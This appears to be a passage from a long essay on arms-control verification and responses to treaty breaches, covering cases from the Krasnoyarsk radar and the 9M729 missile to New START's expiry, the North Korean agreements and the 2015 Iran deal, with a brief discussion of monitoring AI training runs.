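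The Americans could learn what type of missile was leaving the factory, and how many, but not how the factory built them. The Soviets had to trust that the American X-ray machine recorded no more of the SS-25 than agreed, and the two sides argued about its operation into 1990. The Americans had to accept that gate monitoring would reveal nothing about missiles assembled elsewhere. American officials understood that the Soviet Union could hide some violations, as Coe and Vaynman report, but judged the system good enough.

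Nuclear warheads are a harder problem because their radiation can reveal their design. An information barrier is a sealed device that takes a sensitive measurement but shows inspectors only the conclusion. For example, it can measure the radiation from a closed container, check whether the plutonium inside is weapons-grade and exceeds an agreed mass, and show a green or red light. The United States, Russia and the IAEA worked on this approach from 1996 to 2002, and Britain and Norway later built a prototype together.

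The hosts worry that the device secretly stores the measurements, while the inspectors worry that a hidden switch can turn the light green. Whoever handles it last in private could have tampered with it. One remedy is to build several identical copies and let the inspectors choose one at random to use and another to take apart. In 2019, Moritz Kütt and Alexander Glaser built a detector around a processor designed in the 1970s, when nobody had any reason to plant a back door for warhead inspections. Even if nobody has tampered with the device, a green light shows only that the container meets the agreed criteria, and a lump of plutonium might meet them too.

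A zero-knowledge proof, an idea from cryptography, convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. In 2014 Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed a physical version for warheads. Inspectors choose a reference warhead, perhaps at random from a deployed missile, to check whether another item is identical to it. Neutrons pass through each object into an array of detectors, which would normally produce an image of the object's interior.

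To prevent this, the hosts load the detectors beforehand with the negative of the image. If a genuine warhead would add 300 counts at one position, they preload that detector with 700, and if it would add 450 at another, they preload 550. After the measurement, every detector shows about 1,000, so the inspectors see a blank image. The preloaded counts vary randomly in the same way as the measured ones, so the inspectors can't learn anything from the small differences between detectors.

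A cheating host could preload the detectors to match a fake. The host therefore has to prepare two sets, and the inspectors decide at random which to use on the reference warhead and which on the item they are checking. If one set matches the fake, there is a 50 percent chance that the inspectors will use it on the reference warhead and expose the fraud. After five independent rounds, a fake has about a 3 percent chance of escaping detection.

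The detectors need no electronics, which leaves fewer places for a hidden switch. But the hosts must make sure that nobody reads a detector before the measurement, because the negative reveals as much as the image. Misaligning a warhead could also accidentally reveal part of its design. The inspectors must trust that the reference warhead is real, because the method shows only that two objects match. Researchers demonstrated the method in 2016 with blocks of aluminium and steel instead of warheads.

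### Why biological weapons have no inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no standing inspection system. Members may take complaints to the UN Security Council and are supposed to exchange annual reports, which many have failed to send. The Soviet Union signed the treaty and then ran a large secret weapons programme.

Inspectors searching for biological weapons would have much less to look for than in a missile factory. A few vials of bacteria can grow into a large stock within days or weeks, and workers can sterilise the equipment before a visit. Chemical weapons usually require much larger stocks than biological weapons to matter militarily. Biotechnology is also common in civilian industry and hard to distinguish from weapons work, a problem that *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) examines more generally. Useful inspections would therefore have to reach deep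 into drug companies and defence laboratories.

The United States, Britain and Russia tried reciprocal visits under a 1992 agreement. Teams saw civilian sites, including American plants owned by the drug company Pfizer, but the visits ended when the governments could not agree on access to military ones. Coe and Vaynman's theory would predict a breakdown over the military sites.

A wider group of members then spent more than six years negotiating an inspection protocol, until the United States turned it down in 2001. American officials thought the inspections would miss cheats and still expose company secrets and work on defences against biological attack. Daley cautions that governments also disagreed about export controls, so the technology was not the only obstacle. The physical difficulties made these political disputes harder to settle, because an inspection thorough enough to reassure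 one government looked like espionage to another.

### Daley's feedback loop

Daley thinks these problems can reinforce one another. A government worried about collateral inference, meaning what a rival could work out from data collected to check compliance, restricts that data. The rival becomes less certain that the government is complying, and opponents of the agreement use this uncertainty to demand stronger proof. That requires more intrusive monitoring, which increases the government's fear of espionage.

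His main example is an agreement to monitor large AI training runs. A series of reports on chip use might show when a laboratory runs its experiments or how often its computers fail. Combined with satellite images, hiring records and electricity use, even narrow reports could reveal how quickly a state could mobilise its computing power. The inspected state must also consider what future AI systems could learn from stored data. Better analysis could therefore make an agreement harder to reach, even though it could also help inspectors detect violations.

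Daley's proposed remedy is "filterability". The monitoring system itself would have to separate evidence of compliance from everything else, because inspectors' promises to ignore other information would not be enough. The inspected state would also have to be able to verify what the system collected, kept and disclosed. Designers would specify which kinds of attack the system must withstand, limit how long it keeps data, and test what it leaks when someone asks repeated questions or combines the answers with other sources. Daley also wants a panel that both sides trust to test claims about evasion, so that opponents can't keep inventing new reasons to call an agreement unverifiable.

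The gate monitoring at Votkinsk and the red and green lights of an information barrier are partial examples of filterability. Filtering would be harder at data centres, because the work there changes constantly and each new report can add to what a rival knows. Daley acknowledges that nobody has shown filterability to work for large computing clusters against a hostile state, and that it could not limit what intelligence agencies learn from other sources.

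Demands for proof can shrink as well as grow. In the INF talks, American officials asked for less access once they realised that Soviet inspectors would have the same rights in the United States. Reciprocity can therefore restrain these demands, provided the officials who set the standard have their own secrets to protect. It would do less to restrain legislators or commentators who want the agreement to fail.

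## Judging a breach and responding to it

A government can detect a rival's violation and still gain nothing from the discovery. While Washington and Moscow were negotiating over test-ban inspections, the American strategist Fred Iklé (1961) argued in *After Detection* that the political and military consequences of a violation determine whether the violator benefits, however good the monitoring is. He also warned that a democracy might fail to respond because the evidence could be ambiguous and rearming would be expensive. In *Note verbale dated 6 February 2026 from the United States Delegation*, Thomas DiNanno (2026), the US under secretary of state for arms control, quoted Iklé to the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva while explaining why the United States had left two treaties that he said Russia had violated.

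### Who makes the finding

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 gave the United States and the Soviet Union a joint commission that met in private. According to *A History of the ABM Treaty in Russia* (2000), most of the early American complaints concerned ambiguous parts of the text, and the two governments settled them by writing agreed statements. One defined what it meant to test equipment "in ABM mode". A joint commission suits this kind of dispute, but it cannot rule that a member has broken the treaty unless that member agrees, and either side can stop attending. In November 2022 Russia called off a session of the New START commission four days before it was due to start and then refused to set another date, according to *The United States Accuses Russia of Not Complying with New START Treaty* (2023).

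An international body can find a state in breach even when that state objects. In 2020 investigators from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons concluded that the Syrian air force had dropped sarin and chlorine on the town of Ltamenah in March 2017. A year later the member states voted 87 to 15, with 34 abstentions, to suspend Syria's voting rights. Neutral governments had more reason to believe this finding than an accusation from the United States alone. But the finding came three years after the attacks, and the penalty was mild. Anything harsher would have required action by the UN Security Council, where Syria's ally Russia had a veto.

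Under their nuclear treaties, the United States and Russia each judge whether the other is complying. A government can do this quickly and use secret sources, but it is a party to the dispute and may be unwilling to publish the evidence that would persuade others. In 2023 the two governments accused each other of violating New START, and nobody had the authority to decide which was right.

### The radar at Krasnoyarsk

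In 1983 American satellites found a radar under construction in central Siberia. The ABM Treaty allowed each side to build large early-warning radars only along its borders and facing outward, because one inland could guide interceptors for a nationwide missile defence. The Siberian radar stood far inland and pointed north-east across Soviet territory. A press report in the CIA's files, *Siberian Radar Facility Called Most Serious ABM Violation*, gives its size as about 146 by 88 metres. In early 1984 the Reagan administration called the radar "almost certainly" a violation, and a year later it dropped the words "almost certainly".

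The Soviet Union replied that the radar was for tracking objects in space, which the treaty allowed anywhere. In *Considerations On issues relating to “violations” of the ABM Treaty*, a Soviet paper in the National Security Archive, it also accused the United States of putting a new radar of the same type outside its own territory, at Thule in Greenland. Washington said it was only modernising a radar that had stood there before the treaty.

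Soviet officials privately knew the American charge was correct. In a note of 24 December 1986, also published by the National Security Archive, the official Vitaly Katayev wrote that the radar contradicted the treaty because its antenna faced inward, and that it was meant to cover the north-eastern direction of missile attack. The United States was therefore right about the breach but probably wrong to suspect that the radar was part of a nationwide defence.

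The United States stayed in the ABM Treaty but refused to conclude any new treaty on strategic weapons while the radar stood. The U.S. government's *Unilateral Statement Following ABM Treaty Review* (31 August 1988) noted that American diplomats had been demanding the radar's removal for more than five years, and said that even a complete halt in construction would not be enough. If the radar remained, the United States would also have to consider declaring a material breach, and it reserved the right to "appropriate and proportionate responses".

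Moscow spent more than a year trying to get something in return for dismantling the radar. In July 1988 it offered to do so if the United States would observe the ABM Treaty for another nine or ten years, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin Offers to Dismantle Radar Facility*. Observing the treaty would have constrained Reagan's planned missile defence. In October 1988 Moscow stopped construction, and it proposed turning the site into a space research centre. The two sides also argued about how much of the radar had to be destroyed. The U.S. State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* records a Soviet claim that Moscow could keep the building and destroy only the face of one antenna.

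In September 1989 Gorbachev wrote to President George H. W. Bush that the Soviet Union would take down the Krasnoyarsk radar without conditions. According to Arms Control Wonk (2019), his foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, told the US secretary of state that month that the Soviet Union had chosen the site for convenience and to save money. On 23 October Shevardnadze publicly conceded "a clear violation". Demolition began in May 1990, according to the Washington Post's *Big Radar Station Being Dismantled* (1990). The two countries signed START in July 1991.

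### The 9M729 missile

The INF Treaty banned ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, but a state could test a missile of that range from a fixed launcher on land if it intended to deploy the missile only on ships or aircraft.

Daniel Coats said in a November 2018 briefing, *Director of National Intelligence Daniel Coats on Russia's INF Treaty Violation*, that Russia had used this exception to disguise a banned weapon. Russia first tested the 9M729 cruise missile from a fixed launcher at distances well over 500 kilometres, then from a mobile launcher at distances under 500 kilometres. Either set of tests could have been legal on its own, but together they gave Russia a mobile missile with a forbidden range. Coats said development began in the mid-2000s and testing ended in 2015. By late 2018 Russia had fielded several battalions of the missile.

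The United States raised the matter privately in 2013 and announced its finding in 2014, but it did not name the missile until November 2017. Until then, Coats said, Russian officials denied the missile existed and pressed for details that would show how the Americans had detected it. Russia also accused the United States of three violations. It said launchers at an American missile-defence site in Romania could fire Tomahawk cruise missiles, and that armed drones and the target missiles used in defence tests fell under the ban.

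After Washington named the 9M729, Moscow acknowledged the missile but denied that it could fly far enough to violate the treaty. On 23 January 2019 a Russian general told foreign attachés that its maximum range was 480 kilometres, 10 kilometres less than that of the missile it was based on, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia, in Effort to Defuse U.S. Nuclear Dispute, Displays New Missile*. The army also displayed the missile's container and launcher. American officials reportedly did not attend, but they would have learned little about the missile's range from seeing its container.

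By then the United States had declared Russia in material breach and threatened to suspend its own obligations. It gave six months' notice of withdrawal in February 2019, and the treaty ended on 2 August. Sixteen days later the US military fired a Tomahawk from a ground launcher from the same family as those in Romania. The Pentagon said the Romanian installation was different, but the test made the Russian complaint seem more plausible than Washington had suggested.

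Later evidence supports the American finding about the 9M729. In Reuters' *Russia uses missile in Ukraine that led Trump to quit nuclear treaty* (2025), a Ukrainian official said that Russia had fired the missile 23 times since August of that year, and a military source said that one had flown more than 1,200 kilometres. A flight of that length would be hard to reconcile with a maximum range of 480 kilometres, although Ukraine has an interest in making such claims and Russia could have changed the missile since 2019.

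### Why only one breach was reversed

The radar was a fixed building that took years to construct, so the United States had time to object before it worked. Nobody could deny that it existed, and satellites could confirm its demolition. Russia had already deployed the 9M729 when the dispute became public, and the missile was mobile and looked much like legal ones. Even if Russia had promised to destroy every 9M729, the United States would have needed new inspections to verify that it had, because the treaty's inspections had ended in 2001.

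Gorbachev also wanted a treaty reducing strategic weapons, and he could not get one until the radar was gone. The United States had nothing similar to withhold in the 2010s. It had signed New START in 2010, before it raised the missile with Moscow, and it wanted that treaty for its own reasons. Russia also seems to have wanted the missile more than the INF Treaty. Its officials had complained for years that countries such as China were free to build missiles that the treaty barred Russia from building.

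Changes of leadership may have mattered as much as pressure. Construction of the radar began before Gorbachev took office, so he could admit the breach without condemning his own decision, while Russia developed the 9M729 mostly under Vladimir Putin. American aims differed too. The Trump administration also objected that the INF Treaty did not bind China, and Russia accused it of looking for a pretext to leave. If Moscow believed that Washington would leave regardless, it had no reason to give up the missile.

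### Material breach and proportionate response

The legal rules on responding to a breach come mainly from the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which the United States never ratified but largely accepts as customary law. Article 60 defines a material breach as an unjustified repudiation of a treaty, or a violation of a provision essential to its object or purpose. If one party to a two-party treaty commits such a breach, the other may end the treaty or suspend all or part of it. If the treaty has more than two parties, the others can end it only by unanimous agreement, but a state especially harmed by the breach may suspend its own obligations towards the offender.

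International law also permits countermeasures, in which the injured state temporarily withholds something it owes the offender while the treaty stays in force. Countermeasures must aim to bring the offender back into compliance, and they must be proportionate to the injury and, as far as possible, reversible. Many arms control treaties let a party leave on a few months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests, so it can withdraw without proving a breach.

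When the evidence of a breach is uncertain, a proportionate response is useful because a government can reverse it if the suspicion proves wrong. A government that had left the agreement would have to negotiate a new one. A limited response also preserves the parts of a treaty that still work. But it may leave the violator better off, since the injured party is still observing most of its obligations. DiNanno made this complaint about the INF Treaty, which he called a one-way agreement.

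A complete ban makes partial responses harder to design. Under a numerical limit, a state can match its rival's excess, but the INF Treaty allowed neither side any of the missiles it covered. In 2017 the United States began research on such a missile, which the treaty permitted as long as there were no flight tests. The next step would have been to suspend part of the ban and build as many missiles as Russia had, but the United States withdrew instead. Withdrawal allowed it to build missiles that it also wanted against China, and allowed Russia to build more 9M729s openly.

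### New START from suspension to expiry

The dispute over New START began with inspections, which the United States and Russia had agreed to halt in March 2020 because of the pandemic. In August 2022 the United States asked to resume them. Russia then exempted all its sites from inspection under a clause for temporary difficulties, arguing that American travel restrictions kept Russian inspectors from inspecting American sites. In January 2023 the State Department found that Russia had broken its obligations to allow inspections and to attend the joint commission. It did not find that Russia had exceeded the limits on weapons.

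On 21 February 2023 Putin suspended Russia's participation in New START. The Russian foreign ministry cited an American material breach and a fundamental change of circumstances, which is another legal ground for suspending a treaty. Much of its argument concerned American support for Ukraine, which the treaty did not regulate. Russia promised to observe the numerical limits and keep announcing missile launches. The United States called the suspension legally invalid and therefore treated Russia's failure to send data as a further violation.

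The United States responded with countermeasures, listed in the State Department's *U.S. Countermeasures in Response to Russia's Violations of the New START Treaty* (2023). In March 2023 it withheld its half-yearly data on nuclear forces after confirming that Russia would not send its own. From 1 June it stopped reporting the movements of its missiles, revoked the visas of Russian inspectors and declined to share test-flight data. It told Russia about these steps in advance and offered to reverse them if Russia complied. It also stayed within the treaty's numerical limits, published summary figures for its forces, and continued to announce missile launches and major exercises under two older agreements.

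The US countermeasures were close to a textbook case of proportionate response, but they did not bring Russia back into compliance. They mostly withheld things Russia had already shown it could do without, such as inspections, which it had not asked to conduct since February 2020. The United States also did not offer the change of policy on Ukraine that Moscow was demanding. The countermeasures did keep the limits in place for the treaty's last three years, if both sides were observing them. Confidence that they were was falling, and in January 2025 the US government judged that Russia might have exceeded the warhead limit during 2024.

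New START allowed only one extension, which the parties had already used, so it had to end on 5 February 2026. On 22 September 2025 Putin offered to keep its limits for one more year. RFE/RL, an American-funded broadcaster, quoted him as saying that this would work only if the United States did the same and took no steps to "undermine or disrupt the existing balance of deterrence potentials". Russia could check the first condition by counting American launchers. The second condition didn't specify what would be measured or how much change would be a breach, and it was broad enough to cover an American missile shield. Putin did not offer to restore inspections. In October Trump said the proposal sounded "like a good idea", but his government never formally replied.

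As New START expired, Axios' *U.S. and Russia agree to observe New START nuclear pact after expiration* (2026) reported that American and Russian envoys in Abu Dhabi had drafted an understanding to observe its limits for at least six months while they discussed a new treaty. Two of its sources said the draft still needed both presidents' approval. Kremlin spokesman Dmitry Peskov confirmed an understanding that both sides would act responsibly and start talks soon, but he found it "hard to imagine any informal extension", according to Fortune (2026). Trump called for a new and better treaty. On 17 February, according to RFE/RL's *New START*, US assistant secretary of state Christopher Yeaw said of the supposed deal, "I know of no such agreement".

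On 11 February, the Russian foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, told parliament that Russia would respect the New START limits "only as long as the United States does not exceed" them, according to Liang (2026), in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty*. The United States made no matching promise. Five days earlier, DiNanno had told the Geneva conference that American unilateral restraint was over and that the country could deploy warheads it held in reserve if the president decided to.

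The precedent for such an arrangement was SALT II, but it did not limit total warheads. *Responding to Putin's Proposal to Extend New START*, from Stanford University's research centre CISAC, points out that the limit on total warheads is the hardest of New START's limits to check without inspections. Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, note that an American submarine could return to port and leave with more warheads without Russia knowing. They add that without the treaty's definitions, each side can decide for itself what counts as a deployed weapon.

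No talks had begun by August, when the reported six months would have run out. In late September, DeCamp's *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’* (2026) found no sign that either country had deployed extra warheads or launchers, which is reasonable evidence about launchers but weak evidence about warheads. On 19 November, Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met for 80 minutes in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. The next day, Russia's deputy foreign minister said there were no grounds to expect negotiations soon (Lenta.ru, *Рябков оценил возможность продолжения переговоров по ядерному разоружению*, 2026). The Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) notes that the five long-established nuclear powers have had such a dialogue since 2010, without tangible results on arms control.

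### Restraint without inspectors

In the early 1960s, the psychologist Charles Osgood proposed a way for rivals to restrain themselves without first agreeing on a treaty or inspections, which he called graduated and reciprocated initiatives in tension reduction, or GRIT. A state announces a small concession and a date, invites its rival to respond in kind, and carries out the step on schedule whatever the rival has said. It keeps taking such steps for some time even if the rival does nothing. If the rival reciprocates, the next steps can be larger. If the rival tries to take advantage, the state responds firmly, but only enough to restore the earlier position.

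Osgood's plan, GRIT, limits what each step gives away, which reduces the risk of being cheated. No concession may weaken the state's ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack, and each should be easy for the other side to see. The early steps are unconditional, while the larger ones depend on the rival's conduct, so GRIT is more forgiving than tit for tat.

President Kennedy tried something similar in June 1963. In a speech quoted in *Nuclear Norms in an Era of Renewed Nuclear Competition* (Woolf, 2026), he called for "a series of concrete actions and effective agreements" and announced that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other states did not. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on a hotline that month and on the partial test ban by August. The sociologist Amitai Etzioni later presented this period as a test of ideas like Osgood's.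 But the Cuban missile crisis had badly frightened both governments eight months earlier, so they might have reached agreement without Kennedy's speech.

The testing moratorium of 1958 to 1961 had rested on similar promises. In August 1958 President Eisenhower offered to stop testing for a year from the opening of talks on 31 October, and to renew the pledge annually if the Soviet Union refrained from testing and the talks made progress on inspections. The Soviet Union tested twice in the first days of November. Eisenhower said this released the United States from its promise, but he kept to it anyway, and the Soviet tests stopped. At the end of 1959 he let the formal pledge lapse and promised only to give notice before testing again. The Soviet government promised not to resume testing unless a Western power did.

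On 30 August 1961 the Soviet Union announced that it would resume nuclear testing, citing French tests among its reasons. It exploded a bomb two days later and carried out more than fifty tests in about two months, including the largest nuclear explosion in history. It must have prepared for many of them while the moratorium was still in force. The United States tested underground within two weeks but was not ready to test in the atmosphere until April 1962. Monitors could easily see that the moratorium had ended, but they had no agreed indicator to warn them beforehand.

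Neither side could confirm that the other had refrained from small underground tests. In 1960 and 1961, American scientists at Los Alamos secretly carried out about 35 experiments in which nuclear material released less energy than a pound of high explosive. Officials decided that these did not count as tests. Moscow could not dispute this definition because it did not know about the experiments.

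The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives of 1991 went much further than a pause in testing. On 27 September, a month after a failed coup in Moscow, Bush announced that the United States would destroy its ground-launched tactical nuclear weapons, shorter-range weapons for use on or near a battlefield. It would also remove tactical weapons from its ships. He urged the Soviet Union to do the same but did not wait for it to agree. Gorbachev announced similar measures eight days later, and Russian President Boris Yeltsin confirmed and extended them in January 1992. Negotiating a treaty could have taken years, and American officials worried about who would control the Soviet weapons if the country fell apart.

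The United States brought the weapons home by mid-1992 and dismantled thousands of them over the next decade. Moscow moved its tactical warheads from the other former Soviet republics to Russia by May 1992. Neither government has let the other check how many it destroyed. DiNanno claims that Russia failed to remove or destroy its weapons and has since expanded the force. The first claim is hard to believe, because outside estimates put the Soviet stockpile at 13,000 or more tactical warheads in 1991 and Russia's at between one and two thousand today. But Russia may well have kept types of weapon it had promised to eliminate.

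Nobody can settle the argument, because Moscow never declared how many weapons it had at the start. When the US Senate considered New START, it insisted that the administration seek a further agreement on tactical weapons. Successive administrations tried and failed to get one.

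## Releasing benefits in steps: North Korea and Iran

The United States and the Soviet Union both capped their launchers, so each could answer a breach by building more of its own. But when a state gives up a nuclear programme in return for oil, money or an end to sanctions, the two sides exchange different things, and rarely at the same time. If the state closes its plants first, the other side can withhold the benefits, and if the benefits come first, the state can keep its plants.

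### Who moves first

Negotiators usually divide such a bargain into steps. Suppose Brenn has ten plants, each worth 6 to it, and Arden will pay 10 for each one Brenn closes. If Arden pays all 100 in advance, Brenn can take the money and close nothing, but if Arden pays for one plant at a time, it can lose at most 10. Brenn would save 6 by taking the first payment and keeping the first plant, but would give up a profit of 4 on each of the nine remaining plants, or 36 in all.

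The incentive to cooperate weakens towards the end. Brenn has nothing to lose after the tenth payment, so it would keep the tenth plant. Arden expects this and won't pay for that plant, which makes the ninth plant the last one in practice. The same reasoning applies to the ninth, the eighth and so on, back to the first. Real governments don't take the reasoning this far, but negotiators still try to give each side something to lose at the end. They can promise a continuing benefit such as trade, leave money with a third party until inspectors report, hold back the most valuable item, or choose a benefit the giver can take back.

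Each side prefers to make concessions it can reverse and to receive concessions the other side can't take back. A supplier can't recover fuel oil once the recipient has burned it, but a government can reimpose sanctions in a day. A state can restart a reactor it has only shut down, but not one whose core it has filled with concrete.

### The Agreed Framework

North Korea joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985 but did not let the IAEA inspect until 1992. The agency's samples suggested that North Korea had separated plutonium more often than it admitted. When inspectors asked to see two sites that seemed to hold nuclear waste, North Korea refused and, in March 1993, gave notice that it would leave the treaty, though it later suspended the notice. In mid-1994 it unloaded about 8,000 fuel rods from its reactor at Yongbyon. The rods contained enough plutonium for several bombs.

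The United States and North Korea signed the Agreed Framework on 21 October 1994. Its main steps were as follows.

| When due | North Korea | United States and partners | Position in late 2002 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within one month | Freeze the Yongbyon reactor, the reprocessing plant and two larger reactors under construction | – | Freeze had held for eight years |
| From early 1995 | Store the fuel rods and leave the plutonium in them | Ease trade limits; supply fuel oil, rising to 500,000 tonnes a year | Rods in storage; oil often late; main easing of sanctions only in 2000 |
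| Target of 2003 | – | Build two light-water reactors | First concrete poured in August 2002 |
| Before key nuclear parts arrived | Let the IAEA check all past plutonium production | – | Not reached |
| As the new reactors were finished | Send the rods abroad and dismantle the old reactors | Deliver the remaining parts | Not reached |

Light-water reactors are less convenient than the Yongbyon type for making bomb plutonium, and North Korea would have had to import their fuel. The United States, South Korea and Japan set up a consortium in 1995 to build the reactors, with South Korea to pay most of the cost.

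The order of the steps reflected what each side wanted most urgently. Washington got an immediate freeze, which IAEA inspectors living near Yongbyon could easily monitor. North Korea never completed its two unfinished reactors, which could eventually have produced plutonium for dozens of bombs a year. In return, Washington agreed to wait years to learn how much plutonium North Korea had already made. That uncertainty was North Korea's best source of leverage, and the schedule let it keep that leverage until the new reactors were well advanced.

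The American side soon fell behind. Less than three weeks after the signing, Republicans won control of Congress, which had to approve money for the oil every year. Many of them disliked the agreement. The consortium did not sign the main construction contract until December 1999. North Korea caused some of the delay, for example by landing commandos in South Korea from a submarine in 1996.

The agreement also survived a false alarm in 1998, when American intelligence analysts suspected that North Korea was building a secret nuclear plant under a mountain at Kumchang-ri. After long bargaining and a promise of food aid, Americans visited the site in 1999 and 2000 and found empty tunnels that were unsuitable for such a plant. The visits let Washington check its suspicion without ending the freeze.

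### The enrichment dispute

A state can make bombs from highly enriched uranium instead of plutonium, and it can enrich uranium in centrifuges that fit in an ordinary industrial building. In 2002 American intelligence agencies concluded that North Korea was secretly working on uranium enrichment. In October the US diplomat James Kelly confronted North Korean officials in Pyongyang. The Americans were convinced that the officials had admitted to an enrichment programme, but North Korea later denied having admitted it.

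The Agreed Framework did not mention enrichment, but it committed North Korea to carry out a 1992 declaration in which both Koreas had promised not to have enrichment plants. A secret enrichment programme would therefore have violated the agreement but not the freeze, and the cameras at Yongbyon could not have detected it.

Later evidence supports the accusation, but it less clearly supports the claim that a large plant was on the way. Pakistan's president, Pervez Musharraf, wrote in 2006 that the engineer A. Q. Khan had sent North Korea nearly two dozen centrifuges. In 2007 an American intelligence official told the Senate that there was only moderate confidence that a production-scale programme existed. In November 2010 North Korea showed visiting American scientists a hall that appeared to contain about 2,000 centrifuges.

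In November 2002 the consortium's members voted to stop the fuel oil shipments. North Korea removed the seals and cameras at Yongbyon in December, expelled the inspectors and announced in January that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty. During 2003 it said it had extracted the plutonium from the 8,000 rods. In response to a uranium programme that might have been years from producing a bomb, Washington had withdrawn the benefit that kept a much more advanced plutonium programme frozen. Continuing to supply oil would have rewarded a violation, but a smaller penalty, such as pausing work on the new reactors, would have left North Korea with a reason to keep its rods in storage.

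### Action for action, 2005 to 2008

In August 2003 the two Koreas, the United States, China, Japan and Russia began the Six-Party Talks in Beijing. Two years later North Korea promised to abandon all its nuclear weapons and programmes, and the six governments agreed to proceed by "action for action". Under this principle, neither side has to take its next step until the other has verifiably taken its previous one.

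A separate dispute interrupted the bargain almost immediately. In the same week, the US Treasury named Banco Delta Asia, a small bank in Macau, as a money-laundering concern, and the authorities there froze about $25 million in North Korean accounts. North Korea stayed away from the talks for over a year and tested its first nuclear bomb in October 2006.

The six governments agreed on detailed steps in February 2007. North Korea would close Yongbyon within 60 days in return for 50,000 tonnes of fuel oil. It would then disable the plants there and declare all its nuclear programmes, in return for another 950,000 tonnes of oil or equivalent aid. It shut the reactor in July, three months late, after waiting for the $25 million. The United States had agreed to release the money, but commercial banks were so wary of handling it that the Federal Reserve Bank of New York had to help send it through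 Russia. A government that offers financial relief may not be able to make banks deliver it.

By mid-2008 North Korea had completed most of the work to disable Yongbyon and had handed over about 18,000 pages of operating records. In June it blew up the reactor's cooling tower in front of television cameras. This was progress, but the negotiators had designed the disabling work so that reversing it would take only about a year.

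North Korea delivered its declaration on 26 June 2008. It covered plutonium but gave no detailed account of enrichment or of the help Washington believed North Korea had given to a reactor in Syria. President George W. Bush began removing North Korea from the American list of state sponsors of terrorism, one of the promised benefits. Before completing the removal, his government asked for a written plan for checking the declaration, with samples and access to undeclared sites. North Korea objected that it had taken its step and that verification belonged to a later phase. Condoleezza Rice, the US secretary of state, had publicly acknowledged that Washington was moving verification to an earlier phase.

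North Korea stopped disabling the plants in August and began to reverse the work. In October Washington took North Korea off the list after American officials said the two sides had agreed on verification, partly through spoken assurances. In November North Korea denied that it had agreed to let inspectors take samples. The governments failed to agree on a written plan in December, and aid stopped with about three quarters of the promised fuel and equipment delivered. North Korea left the talks in April 2009 after the UN condemned its launch of a long-range rocket, and tested another bomb the next month.

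Samples mattered because they could have shown how much plutonium the reactor had made over its lifetime, which the IAEA had been trying to establish since 1992. Negotiators postponed the question in 1994 and again in 2007, and both agreements collapsed before North Korea had to answer it. Postponement brought useful restraint at Yongbyon in the meantime, but it also let North Korea collect years of benefits without revealing whether it was willing to give up its weapons.

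### Iraq and relief that nobody expected

After the Gulf War, the UN Security Council promised to end its ban on Iraqi exports, chiefly oil, once it agreed that Iraq had given up its prohibited weapons. But President George H. W. Bush said in 1991 that he did not want to lift sanctions while Saddam Hussein remained in power. In 1997 Madeleine Albright, the US secretary of state, rejected the view that sanctions should end if Iraq met its weapons obligations. The United States could veto a finding that Iraq had complied, so Saddam had little reason to expect that full disclosure would bring relief.

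The coup plots linked to earlier inspections gave Saddam Hussein a separate reason to obstruct the inspectors. Iraq had also earned much of the suspicion it faced by concealing its biological weapons programme until 1995. Even so, it acted as we would expect of a government that thought compliance would bring no reward. It ended cooperation with the inspectors on 31 October 1998, the same day that President Clinton signed a law supporting Saddam's removal.

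### The 2015 agreement with Iran

Iran and six powers (the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China) first tried a small exchange. Under an interim deal of November 2013, Iran stopped enriching uranium to 20 percent and diluted or converted its existing stock. In return, it received $4.2 billion of its frozen oil money in eight instalments over six months. Two instalments, of $450 million each, depended on progress with the dilution. Neither side risked much by trusting the other, and the IAEA reported every month on what Iran had done.

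The full agreement of July 2015, the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, turned Iran's programme into a set of numbers.

| Indicator | Before | Limit | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Installed centrifuges | About 19,000 | 6,104, of which 5,060 could enrich uranium | 10 years |
| Enrichment level | Up to 20 percent until 2014 | 3.67 percent | 15 years |
| Stock of low-enriched uranium | About 10,000 kg | 300 kg, counted as uranium hexafluoride | 15 years |
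| Heavy water, for a reactor that could make plutonium | – | 130 tonnes, later 90 | 15 years |
| Reactor at Arak | Under construction | Core filled with concrete, new design | Permanent for the old core |

The permitted stock contained about 7.4 kg of uranium-235, a tenth of the IAEA's significant quantity for low-enriched uranium. American officials estimated that the limits would lengthen the time Iran needed to produce enough material for one bomb from two or three months to about a year. The IAEA also monitored centrifuge workshops and uranium mills, so a secret enrichment plant would have needed secret supplies of centrifuges and uranium. If Iran objected to a visit to an undeclared site, it could dispute the request for up to 24 days before it had to admit inspectors.

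Iran took its largest steps first. It moved more than 13,000 centrifuges into storage under IAEA seal, shipped about 11 tonnes of low-enriched uranium material to Russia and filled the Arak core with concrete. On 16 January 2016 the IAEA confirmed that Iran had completed the required steps, and the United States and the European Union lifted their main nuclear sanctions the same day. Because relief depended on the IAEA's finding, Iran could not obtain it just by declaring that it had complied, nor could the United States delay it by disputing the finding.

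Both governments kept the ability to reverse their concessions. Iran had stored most of its centrifuges instead of destroying them. The American president had waived many sanctions without asking Congress to repeal them, so a later president could stop renewing the waivers. Iran regained access to tens of billions of dollars and roughly doubled its oil exports, but large European banks still avoided doing business there because other American sanctions remained.

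The IAEA reported every three months that Iran was within the main limits. The exceptions were small. Iran exceeded the heavy-water limit twice in 2016, by less than a tonne, and exported the excess each time. Opponents of the agreement mostly objected to its terms, saying that important limits would expire after 10 or 15 years and that it did not restrict Iran's ballistic missiles.

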